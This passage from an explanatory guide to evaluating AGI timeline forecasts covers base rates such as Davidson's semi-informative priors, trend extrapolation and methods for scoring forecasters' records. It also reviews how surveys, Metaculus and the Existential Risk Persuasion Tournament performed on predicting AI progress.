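| Transformative technologies scientists were pursuing in 2020 | Ten attempts, under 0.5 successes expected per decade | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Below 4.8% |
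| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 solved each year | 1/170 | 6.4% | 4.0% |

The first class alone allows anything from 0.5% to 12%. It rests on 11 scientific and technological achievements that took a median of 75 years. The list includes only successes, so Davidson lowers his cautious estimate to account for fields where researchers tried and failed. The conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least informative class because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range for *f* of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

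The start date matters less than one might expect. With *f* = 1/100 and a count that starts in 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020, is 8.9%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts this to 0.2% if an ancient year counts as much as a modern one. If each year instead counts in proportion to its economic growth, the millennia before 1956 are worth only about 220 modern years, and the estimate is 4.0%. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the 8.9% to 12%.

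### Counting computation instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort if the field is growing quickly. Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, or a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. A simplified version of the computation-based calculation shows why it gives a higher probability.

1. Davidson starts from the computation that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 computing was 100 billion times cheaper, and training the language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. The largest run had therefore grown by 17.7 factors of ten.
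2. He expects computing to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036, and the largest run to cost between $100 million and $100 billion. That adds 3.3 to 6.3 factors of ten.
3. With *f* = 1/300, someone in 1956 would have given even odds of AGI within 299 years. Research in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, so the total would double about 18 times in that period. From a study of image recognition, Davidson estimates that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of computation. Even odds therefore correspond to about 91 doublings, or 27.3 factors of ten.

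The chance of no AGI by 2036 is then (27.3 + 17.7) / (27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3), or 93%, with the lower spending, and 88% with the higher. The chance of AGI is therefore 7% or 12%, close to the report's 7% and 13%. It is 4.2% when trials are calendar years. Computation has grown about three times as fast as the third step allows for, so each calendar year contains about three years' worth of trials. The probability doesn't triple, because the failures before 2020 also count for more.

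Davidson combines this with estimates based on the computation in brains and in evolution to get a central figure of 15% for computation-based trials, compared with 8% for research-based ones. His overall estimate starts with equal weights on the three kinds of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, then shifts weight away from the versions that assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020. This gives a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He also calculated that the 8% would drop to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, which makes 4.6% the better figure to compare with a forecast made today.

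This estimate isn't wholly independent of the forecasts it is meant to test. Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy and took his projections of computing prices and spending from a draft of Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report. Anyone who averages his estimate with hers counts those projections twice.

The method also leaves out what AI can already do. It counts each training run as a success or a failure, so a system that falls just short of AGI lowers the estimate as much as GPT-3 does. Suppose the largest run in 2026 used a thousand times the computation of GPT-3, and runs grow another thousandfold by 2036. The formula then gives about a 6% chance of AGI in that period, regardless of how capable the systems built so far are. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose so that people could add it to his starting estimate. He warns that the omission makes the near-term probabilities too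 high, since AI in 2020 was plainly not a year or two from AGI. In 2026 it's less obvious whether the omission makes them too high or too low.

A commenter under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual explanation of the report, makes the more basic objection that it makes no sense to single out a "first trial" of AGI research or give it a probability, let alone one that governs all later trials. Davidson agrees that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. When he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%. So the choice of model matters less than the chance assumed for the first hundred years, which comes from someone's judgement about which past projects AGI resembles.

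### Past predictions of AI

Earlier predictions are another possible reference class. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some made as early as the 1950s, and converted each into a single median date. It reported that experts contradicted one another, that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures, and that the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away. If all of this were true, a new expert forecast of AGI in twenty years would deserve very little weight.

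Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. This could put an expert who gave reasons among the non-experts, and a journalist who quoted an expert among the experts. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. The abstract of Armstrong and Sotala's paper still includes the mistaken finding.

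Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's field, and Grace published his figures:

| Forecaster | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Forecasts of dates one or two decades away are still popular, mainly among AGI researchers and futurists.

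The claim about past failures is also weaker than it looks. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, Armstrong and Sotala compared failed predictions with all predictions, not old predictions with new ones. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compared old with new, using the 65 predictions left after removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries. Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. Six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but a survey of 63 researchers in the 1970s wasn't much more optimistic than modern surveys. AI Impacts also found no relation between forecasters' ages and how soon they expected AI, which doesn't support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes.

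Counting how many of these predictions came true doesn't give a useful base rate. None of those whose dates had passed by 2012 had come true, but that would be the case whether AGI was five years away or five hundred, because every expired prediction of a one-off event is wrong until the event happens. In 1902, a year before the first powered flight, every expired prediction of it had failed too.

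The steady distance is more useful, because if people would say "twenty years" whether or not AGI was near, hearing them say it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Forecasters who respond to evidence should sometimes shorten their timelines by more than the time that has passed. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence did shorten this quickly, falling from 38 years away in 2022 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. But the last two figures are both in the window that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular.

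### Extending a trend

Forecasters can also use a single quantity's own past as the reference class. If something has grown at a steady rate for years, that rate is a natural first guess for the next few. Sarma and colleagues consider some inputs to AI forecasts useful for this, because growth in computation follows from hardware economics and AI performance has risen fairly regularly with scale. Benchmark scores are a poorer choice, since leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, leaving a short trend that stops well before AGI.

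The reader still has to choose how much of the past to extrapolate from. Suppose, in round numbers, that AI can now handle 16-hour tasks, and that the length of task it can handle has doubled every seven months on average since 2019 but every four months since 2024. Tasks of about 2,000 hours, a working year, are seven doublings away. Counting from October 2026, AI would reach them in November 2030 if the trend since 2019 holds, or in February 2029 if the trend since 2024 does. If AGI requires tasks a thousand times longer than that, the dates become 2036 and 2032.

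The long trend has more data behind it and includes both fast and slow periods. The recent one may be a better guide if something has changed permanently, such as the training method. But almost any noisy series has a stretch that looks faster than the rest, and it's easy to find one by choosing the starting point after seeing the data. A forecaster who prefers the recent trend should say what caused the change and why the cause will last. Her explanation is more credible if she gave it before the latest results came in. Without such an explanation, it is safer to give each trend's projected date a probability than to average the two into a year that neither trend supports.

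### The dispute over the "outside view"

Forecasters often call estimates like these the outside view, as opposed to an inside view based on the details of the case. Kokotajlo (*Taboo "Outside View"*, 2021) argues that people should stop using the term. The term originally meant taking a frequency from a set of similar cases, called a reference class. He had since heard people use it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, correcting for a community's bias, and the feeling that AGI sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class. Cotra's model appears on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of inside views.

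Kokotajlo worries that these other methods get undeserved credibility from being grouped with reference class forecasting. Studies have shown that reference classes improve forecasts in some circumstances, but they haven't shown the same for bias corrections sized by intuition, such as adding five years because one's friends are enthusiasts. He also accepted Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that much of what people call reference class forecasting is only analogy, with fewer cases and looser similarities. A commenter suggested treating an argument as an analogy if AGI differs more from the chosen cases than they differ from one another. By that test, most base rates for AGI are analogies, including Davidson's, though he at least says which cases he used and how much he trusts them.

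In a critical review under the post, the reviewer argues that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" too, and that this is no reason to give up the words. The reviewer finds the distinction helpful in practice and would only ask people to say more precisely what they mean. Another commenter sees a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice sensible but stood by his own. He said the disagreement depended on how the term worked in actual conversations, and that neither side had data on this.

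When someone says that "the outside view" implies AGI is far away, the reader can ask which cases they counted, how they chose them and what forecasts the other obvious choices would give. If they can't name any cases, they have offered an opinion and should defend it as one. Saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" also helps, because it makes clear that there are others.

### Asking what closes the gap

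A forecast far from the base rate may still be right, since the base rate leaves out most of what people know about AI. The forecaster should be able to say which evidence accounts for the difference. Rearranged, the formula for recovering a prior shows how strong that evidence has to be:

evidence needed = forecast odds / base-rate odds

Imran gives AGI by 2036 a 50% chance, or odds of 1:1. Davidson's 4.6% is odds of about 1:21, so to get from there to his own forecast, Imran needs evidence that is 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. He first points to AI systems that complete day-long software tasks. He thinks it 90% likely that such systems would exist by now if AGI is coming by 2036, and 15% likely if it isn't, which is a ratio of 6 to 1. He also cites how much AI contributes to AI research, which he considers twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2036, given the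 first piece of evidence. The combined ratio of 12 to 1 raises Davidson's 4.6% to about 37%, so Imran has to find more evidence or lower his forecast.

Imran can't add the growth in computation, because Davidson's figure already includes it. The 15% may also be too low, since many people in 2020 who expected AGI in the 2060s might have expected AI to handle day-long software tasks by now. If the right figure is 45%, the ratio falls from 6 to 2, and he ends up at only 16%.

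The same test applies to forecasts below the base rate. A sceptic who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 0.5% needs evidence of nearly 10 to 1 against it. The seventy years of failure don't count towards this, because the base rate already includes them. She would have to argue, for example, that today's systems have a flaw that is far more likely to exist if AGI is distant than if it is near.

Forecasts that sound cautious can also require a lot of evidence. The LEAP experts' median answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, once the condition that it arrives before 2100 is removed. With *f* = 1/300 and calendar years as trials, the chance by 2039 is 3.4%. The definitions aren't identical, but on these numbers the experts' forecast requires evidence that raises the odds by a factor of about seven.

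Finally, the reader should repeat the calculation with another defensible base rate. If Imran starts from 2.6%, the calendar-year figure for *f* = 1/300, his 12 to 1 evidence raises his probability only to 25%. With *f* = 1/50 he starts from 7.8%, and the same evidence raises it to the 50% he first announced.

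## Assembling and scoring a forecaster's record

How far to trust a forecast that differs sharply from the base rate depends partly on how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. Admirers tend to remember the hits and critics the misses, so a reader who wants a fair record usually has to assemble it. The procedure is simple but slow:

1. Write down a sampling rule before looking at any outcomes, such as "every claim with a deadline in her blog posts and interviews from 2019 to 2024".
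2. Collect every claim the rule covers. If she repeated a claim in several interviews, count it once.
3. Record the exact wording, the date, the deadline and the probability, and save a copy of the page.
4. Ask someone outside her community to decide whether each claim came true, preferably without knowing who made it.
5. Find a simple benchmark forecast of the same event from the same day.
6. Score her forecasts and the benchmark in the same way, and compare them.

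### Choosing and judging the claims

A sampling rule matters most for famous forecasters, since some of them are famous only because they were right. Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this problem in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He had the consultancy Arb Research examine Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, science fiction writers who thought a lot about future technology but clearly don't owe their fame to correct predictions. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu chose people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to evaluate. Both rules are defensible, but Luu judged the record of futurists to be quite bad, according to a forum post introducing his analysis, whereas Karnofsky thought it seemed fine. A verdict on futurists is therefore hard to interpret without the list of people and their grades.

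Cherry-picking is harder when the forecaster has published a full list of predictions. *The Year 2000*, a book from the Hudson Institute, contains 100 technology predictions, and Open Philanthropy recounts that Richard Albright later assessed all of them. When there is no such list, an assessor can draw claims at random. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong describes drawing ten of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 this way. He judged five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one unclassifiable.

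Armstrong split the predictions in a 1999 book by Kurzweil into 172 statements. He didn't want to rely on his own judgement, so he recruited volunteers to assess them. According to his account, eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so anyone who stopped after thirty would still have assessed a random sample.

Kurzweil had also graded his own predictions. Armstrong read those grades after finishing his first assessment, and found that Kurzweil had interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Even neutral assessors have to decide how to interpret predictions. Commenters under *Kurzweil's predictions* disagreed about whether telephone menus that recognise a caller's voice fulfilled a prediction about routine business transactions. Another commenter noted that Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text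 into predictions at different points, and that "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually or occasionally Y. It is best to settle such questions before anyone looks at the outcomes.

Assessing hundreds of claims by hand takes weeks. In January 2025, *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* reported promising early results from automating parts of Arb's method with language models. This could make records much faster to compile, but someone should still check a random sample of the grades, particularly when the forecaster is so famous that the model may have learned other people's opinions of her.

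### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a forecaster, Clara, published ten forecasts on 10 January 2025 about events that might happen by the end of that year. The benchmark for each event is the median forecast on a public forecasting platform on the same day. Clara, the events and the outcomes are invented.

| Claim | Clara | Benchmark | Happened? | Clara's Brier score | Benchmark's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
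| Best score on a coding test passes 70% | 90% | 80% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| A new model accepts hour-long videos | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Best score on a maths test passes 50% | 90% | 80% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| An AI agent books trips correctly in 9 of 10 trials | 90% | 80% | No | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| A company announces a $1 billion training run | 70% | 50% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| The price of a given level of performance halves | 70% | 80% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.04 |
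| A certain laboratory releases its next large model | 70% | 60% | No | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| A government caps the size of training runs | 20% | 30% | No | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| A certain AI company's revenue falls | 20% | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A freely downloadable model tops a ranking | 20% | 30% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.223** | **0.200** |

The Brier score of a single forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Clara gave the coding claim 90% and it came true, so her score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so comparing scores across papers requires knowing which version each paper uses.

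The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the coding claim it is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Clara gave the travel claim 90% and it failed. She had therefore given the actual outcome 10%, so her score is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Her average is 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the benchmark and 0.69 for someone who always says 50%.

The two scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize extreme confidence when it is wrong. If Clara had given the travel claim 99.9%, her Brier score for it would have risen only from 0.81 to 0.998, but her log score would have tripled to 6.9. At 100%, her log score would have been infinite, and so would her average across all her forecasts. The Brier score therefore suits records with careless round numbers, while the log score is better for identifying people who call things certain when they aren't.

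With either score, a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes. If Clara thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, she can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.25.

A calibration table groups the forecasts by stated probability:

| Clara's forecast | Number of forecasts | Number that came true | Share that came true |
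|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

A forecaster who misses one of four forecasts made at 90% looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 34% chance of missing at least one of four such forecasts if they are independent. Calibration also isn't the same as skill. If six of ten events happen, someone who gave each a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown any ability to tell which six would happen.

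Clara beat the person who always says 50%, but she would have scored better still by copying the benchmark. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* warns that forecasters can score very well by copying the crowd, without contributing much. The benchmark has to come from the same day as the forecast because questions usually get easier as the deadline approaches. Someone who forecast the coding result in November would have had ten more months of evidence than Clara. If no platform asked the question, the assessor can use a fixed rule, such as extending the previous year's trend, and apply it to every claim of that kind.

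### Claims without probabilities

Most public claims don't come with a probability. The best solution is to ask the forecaster for one before the deadline, because afterwards she may remember having been more confident about her hits than about her misses.

When it's too late to ask forecasters what probability they meant by a phrase, an assessor who doesn't know the outcomes can assign the phrase a range and score both ends. If "probably" means 55% to 85%, a "probably" that fails gets a Brier score between 0.30 and 0.72. If one forecaster beats another whichever end the assessor uses, the ranking doesn't depend much on what "probably" meant. If the order changes, the assessor can't tell from the record which forecaster is better.

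Another method is to compare a forecaster's number of hits with the sum of the benchmark probabilities for the same claims. If 12 of a forecaster's 20 predictions came true and the platform's probabilities for those 20 add up to 9, they had three more hits than the platform's probabilities implied. A claim that AGI "could" arrive by 2027 can't fail, so it gets no score, but the assessor should still report how many such claims the forecaster made.

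### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people forum users deferred to most, had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He supported this with six examples of what he saw as overconfidence:

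| When | What Yudkowsky believed or did, according to Garfinkel | Can an assessor score it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default cause human extinction | The date failed, but it had no probability |
| 2001 | His team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It failed, again without a probability |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would build an AI that suddenly improved itself and took over | Not yet |
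| Early 2010s | The arguments for AI catastrophe were close to decisive | Only by judging the arguments |
| Mid-2010s | Theorems about consistent choices strongly supported concern about AI | Only by judging the arguments |
| Up to 2022 | He hadn't publicly taken account of these mistakes | No, it isn't a forecast |

Only the first two are dated predictions that clearly failed, and Yudkowsky made both when he was about twenty. A critic pointed out that the original text of the second called the date "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding, so it would be unfair to score it as a confident forecast.

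The same critic compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly school essay, and noted that Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel replied that few young people start an organisation and devote years to preventing a catastrophe they expect within a decade, and that the old prediction closely resembles the current one. Another commenter added that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. That seems right, but an assessor should also note whether the forecaster has changed how he forecasts, because that affects how much weight an old miss deserves now.

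Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. In a footnote he defended the selection because Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. Critics objected that a list of misses isn't a representative sample, and one was confident they could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. Simple arithmetic supports the objection, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to each of a hundred claims will still get about twenty wrong, and a critic could fill several posts with those misses alone.

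Garfinkel later explained that, some years before writing the post, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. For the post, he picked the examples that came to mind first. He then realised he couldn't defend them as representative, but didn't want to spend the time on a full accounting. He accepted that the post did too little to support its central claim about deference, but still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

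A full accounting would apply the same rule to other people. The 2008 example comes from Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who put more emphasis on computing power and data. Garfinkel thinks Hanson looks better in hindsight. But Hanson also praised Cyc, an AI project that Garfinkel considers a clear dead end, so a critic searching only for Hanson's misses would have found one.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different objection. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground, and argued that most people without a mixed record have never made a big claim. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but preferred to correct for that and give the corrected worldview substantial weight. He also warned that track records favour people who state all-things-considered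 views, because taking other people's opinions into account makes a forecaster more accurate without adding anything new.

Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky could be unusually innovative without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. The first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. Pioneers may be attached to their ideas, and some are early only because they are too confident. Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal.

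The analysis of Metaculus contributions shows how both men can be partly right. A poor forecast can still improve the crowd's estimate by pulling it in the right direction. Suppose the crowd says 90%, one forecaster says 5%, and the right figure is 60%. His forecast is further off than the crowd's, but the crowd's would improve if it moved a tenth of the way towards his, to 81.5%.

How much the distinction matters depends on the decision. One commenter argued that exact probabilities matter a great deal to people who have to act now. By this reasoning, someone who thinks AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone should value work against extinction from pandemics one ten-thousandth as much as if AI posed no threat, while someone who puts the risk below 50% should discount that work by less than half. Readers of timeline forecasts are usually in a similar position, because they want a probability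 to plan with. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason for them to read his arguments, but they should base their trust in his numbers on his accuracy. Garfinkel's list gives some reason to expect those numbers to be overconfident, but it can't show by how much.

### How little a short record proves

Even a complete and fairly judged record may be too short to rank anyone. Clara's average Brier score was 0.023 worse than the benchmark's, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.05 to 0.10, so she could easily be more accurate than the benchmark.

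To see how many questions it takes, suppose two forecasters differ by 0.02 in expected Brier score. On each question, subtract one forecaster's score from the other's, and suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. After *n* independent questions, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.15/√*n* either side of the average difference. If the average comes out at 0.02, the interval excludes zero when

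*n* > (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216

Even 216 questions may not be enough, because the observed average difference will fall below 0.02 about half the time. It takes about 440 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few records on AI are anywhere near that long. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions, which on the same assumptions is enough to detect only differences of about 0.05 or more.

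The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and AI questions from a single year are not. If progress is faster than expected, benchmark scores, revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete may all exceed the forecasts, and whoever expected fast progress will score better on all of them. The formula for correlated forecasters also works for correlated questions. With a correlation of only 0.1 between the per-question differences, 216 questions provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Questions from other years help much more than extra ones from the same year, particularly if progress was slow in some of those years.

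A short record can still reveal a large error. Suppose someone assigns a 95% probability to each of ten independent claims, and six turn out to be false. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly about three times in a million. The result would be less surprising if the claims were correlated, but a reader should still not take that person's 95% at face value.

### How a record can flatter

| Failure | Signs | What to do |
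|---|---|---|
| The forecaster counts vague claims as hits | Two assessors disagree, or the forecaster explains the meaning only after the event | Fix the meaning in advance, and leave out claims nobody can judge |
| The forecaster has deleted or reworded claims | The blog has gaps, edits follow outcomes, or the only source is a later summary | Use archived copies and other people's quotations |
| The questions were easy | The benchmark was almost always above 95% or below 5% | Report the margin over the benchmark |
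| One famous call made the forecaster's name | Every profile mentions the same prediction | Collect the other bold claims from the same years |

Some claims are too vague for anyone to assess. One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 was that a growing part of most employment would be concerned with the employee's own learning. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* tried to interpret this claim and a neighbouring one, and had to ask what Kurzweil was talking about.

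A famous correct prediction is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because people single it out after they know the outcome. If a thousand pundits each make one prediction with a 2% chance of coming true, about twenty will be right, and those twenty will get the attention. A correct prediction counts for more if the forecaster gave a correct and specific reason in advance, since a lucky guess is less likely to come with one. The same applies to a sceptic known for predicting that one AI product would fail.

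### What predicts later accuracy

Psychologists have used large tournaments on geopolitical questions to study who forecasts well. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) assessed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. The more accurate forecasters tended to do better on reasoning tests, be more open-minded and know more about politics. Atanasov (2021) describes a study of over 400,000 forecasts that looked at how people revise their opinions, including how often and by how much. People who revised often tended to be more accurate.

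Past accuracy is a better guide to a forecaster's future accuracy once many of their questions have resolved. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, followed 326 volunteers who forecast 188 questions in 2018. Before any question had resolved, intelligence tests, thinking style, political knowledge and background explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. After 80 questions had resolved, a model that added each person's accuracy and activity, and allowed for the difficulty and timing of the questions, explained 57%. When the model used a simpler average of accuracy that didn't allow for timing, it explained 34%. With fewer than 40 resolved questions, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted later accuracy better than their past accuracy did, though this didn't hold in a second season with paid participants.

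After only 20 resolved questions, what people had done in the tournament was already more informative than the tests. Twenty questions can roughly sort hundreds of people whose skill varies widely, but they can't separate two forecasters who are nearly equal, which is why that comparison needs 216. The organisers of an earlier tournament picked its superforecasters by their rank after about nine months and over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

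Other researchers, including Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, have developed tests to identify good forecasters without the wait. A team led by Himmelstein reports that its one-hour *Forecasting Proficiency Test* explains 75% of the variance in accuracy, though a newsletter article about the test puts the figure at more than 60%. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating probabilities predicted accuracy even after the team controlled for general intelligence. Only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a mediocre test result is not enough reason to dismiss a good record.

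Another method scores people by how closely they agree with their peers. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) found in *The Wisdom of Many in Few* that this can identify talented forecasters before any question resolves, although past accuracy remains the best predictor. The method is risky for AI timelines, because in a community whose members copy one another, the people who copy most would score well.

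None of this research shows who is good at forecasting AGI. Most of the questions Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied closed within a few months, and the forecasters often had to research unfamiliar subjects. Careful research and frequent updating probably help with longer forecasts too, but knowing AI well may matter more on AI questions. A long record on AI questions should therefore count for more than a superb one on elections. If neither forecaster has much of a record, readers can compare their test scores and habits instead.

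## What scored forecasts of AI progress have shown

Researchers have scored AI forecasts from several groups, and the results seem to conflict. Panels of experts and superforecasters mostly expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, but most of the well-known people who predicted breakthroughs for 2025 were too early. Much of the difference comes from who made the forecasts, what they predicted and when researchers scored them.

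### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

In 2016, 352 researchers answered AI Impacts' first survey, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Besides human-level AI, they gave dates for 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry, playing Angry Birds and writing a top-forty hit. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared the median answers with what AI could publicly do by February 2023. The researchers had expected about 9 of the milestones by then, and Levermore judged that 10 had happened. Their Brier score was 0.19. It would have been worse, at 0.26 or 0.27, if all their waiting times had been 1.5 times longer or 1.5 times shorter, so they seem to have got the overall pace about right.

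The researchers were less clearly right about which milestones would come first. Someone who expected 9 of the 32 milestones to be met but didn't know which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. That differs from the researchers' score by 0.03, which could easily be luck over 32 questions. AI moved faster than they expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

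Levermore decided alone which milestones AI had reached, and thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. If it was 15, the researchers clearly expected progress to be slower than it was. Their answers also depended on the wording. When asked for a date, they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-forty hit within ten years, but when asked for the probability of this happening within ten years, they said 27.5%. Levermore scored only the date answers. The ten-year period for the probability answers ended in 2026.

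Metaculus scored its own AI forecasts after a critic called them little better than chance. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the median of its users' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, and a weighted average that favours forecasters with good records scored 0.182. The critic's higher figure of 0.237 came from a smaller set of questions. Metaculus also calculated that perfectly calibrated forecasters would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were hard to predict. This is a fair defence against the charge of guessing, but the questions covered funding, laws and company strategy, so the score is weak evidence of how well people forecast what AI can do.

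A separate Metaculus tournament is more informative about the direction of the errors. Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned it in 2019, published an analysis of the 69 questions (out of 111) that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, so the forecasts as a whole leaned neither fast nor slow. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies. According to the analysis, some of these measures have little to do with AI progress. For example, one covered supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

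### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

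By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, four of them about AI benchmarks or contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
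| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so. If the four results were independent, the experts' forecasts would have made all four together about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four were surprising largely because language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as one surprise, the evidence favors the experts by a factor of between two and four.

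Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but both groups expected their own field to advance quickly. The AI experts may have been more accurate partly because AI did advance quickly.

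Over all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who were as accurate as a participant near the third percentile. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no sign that the median beat the trend rule.

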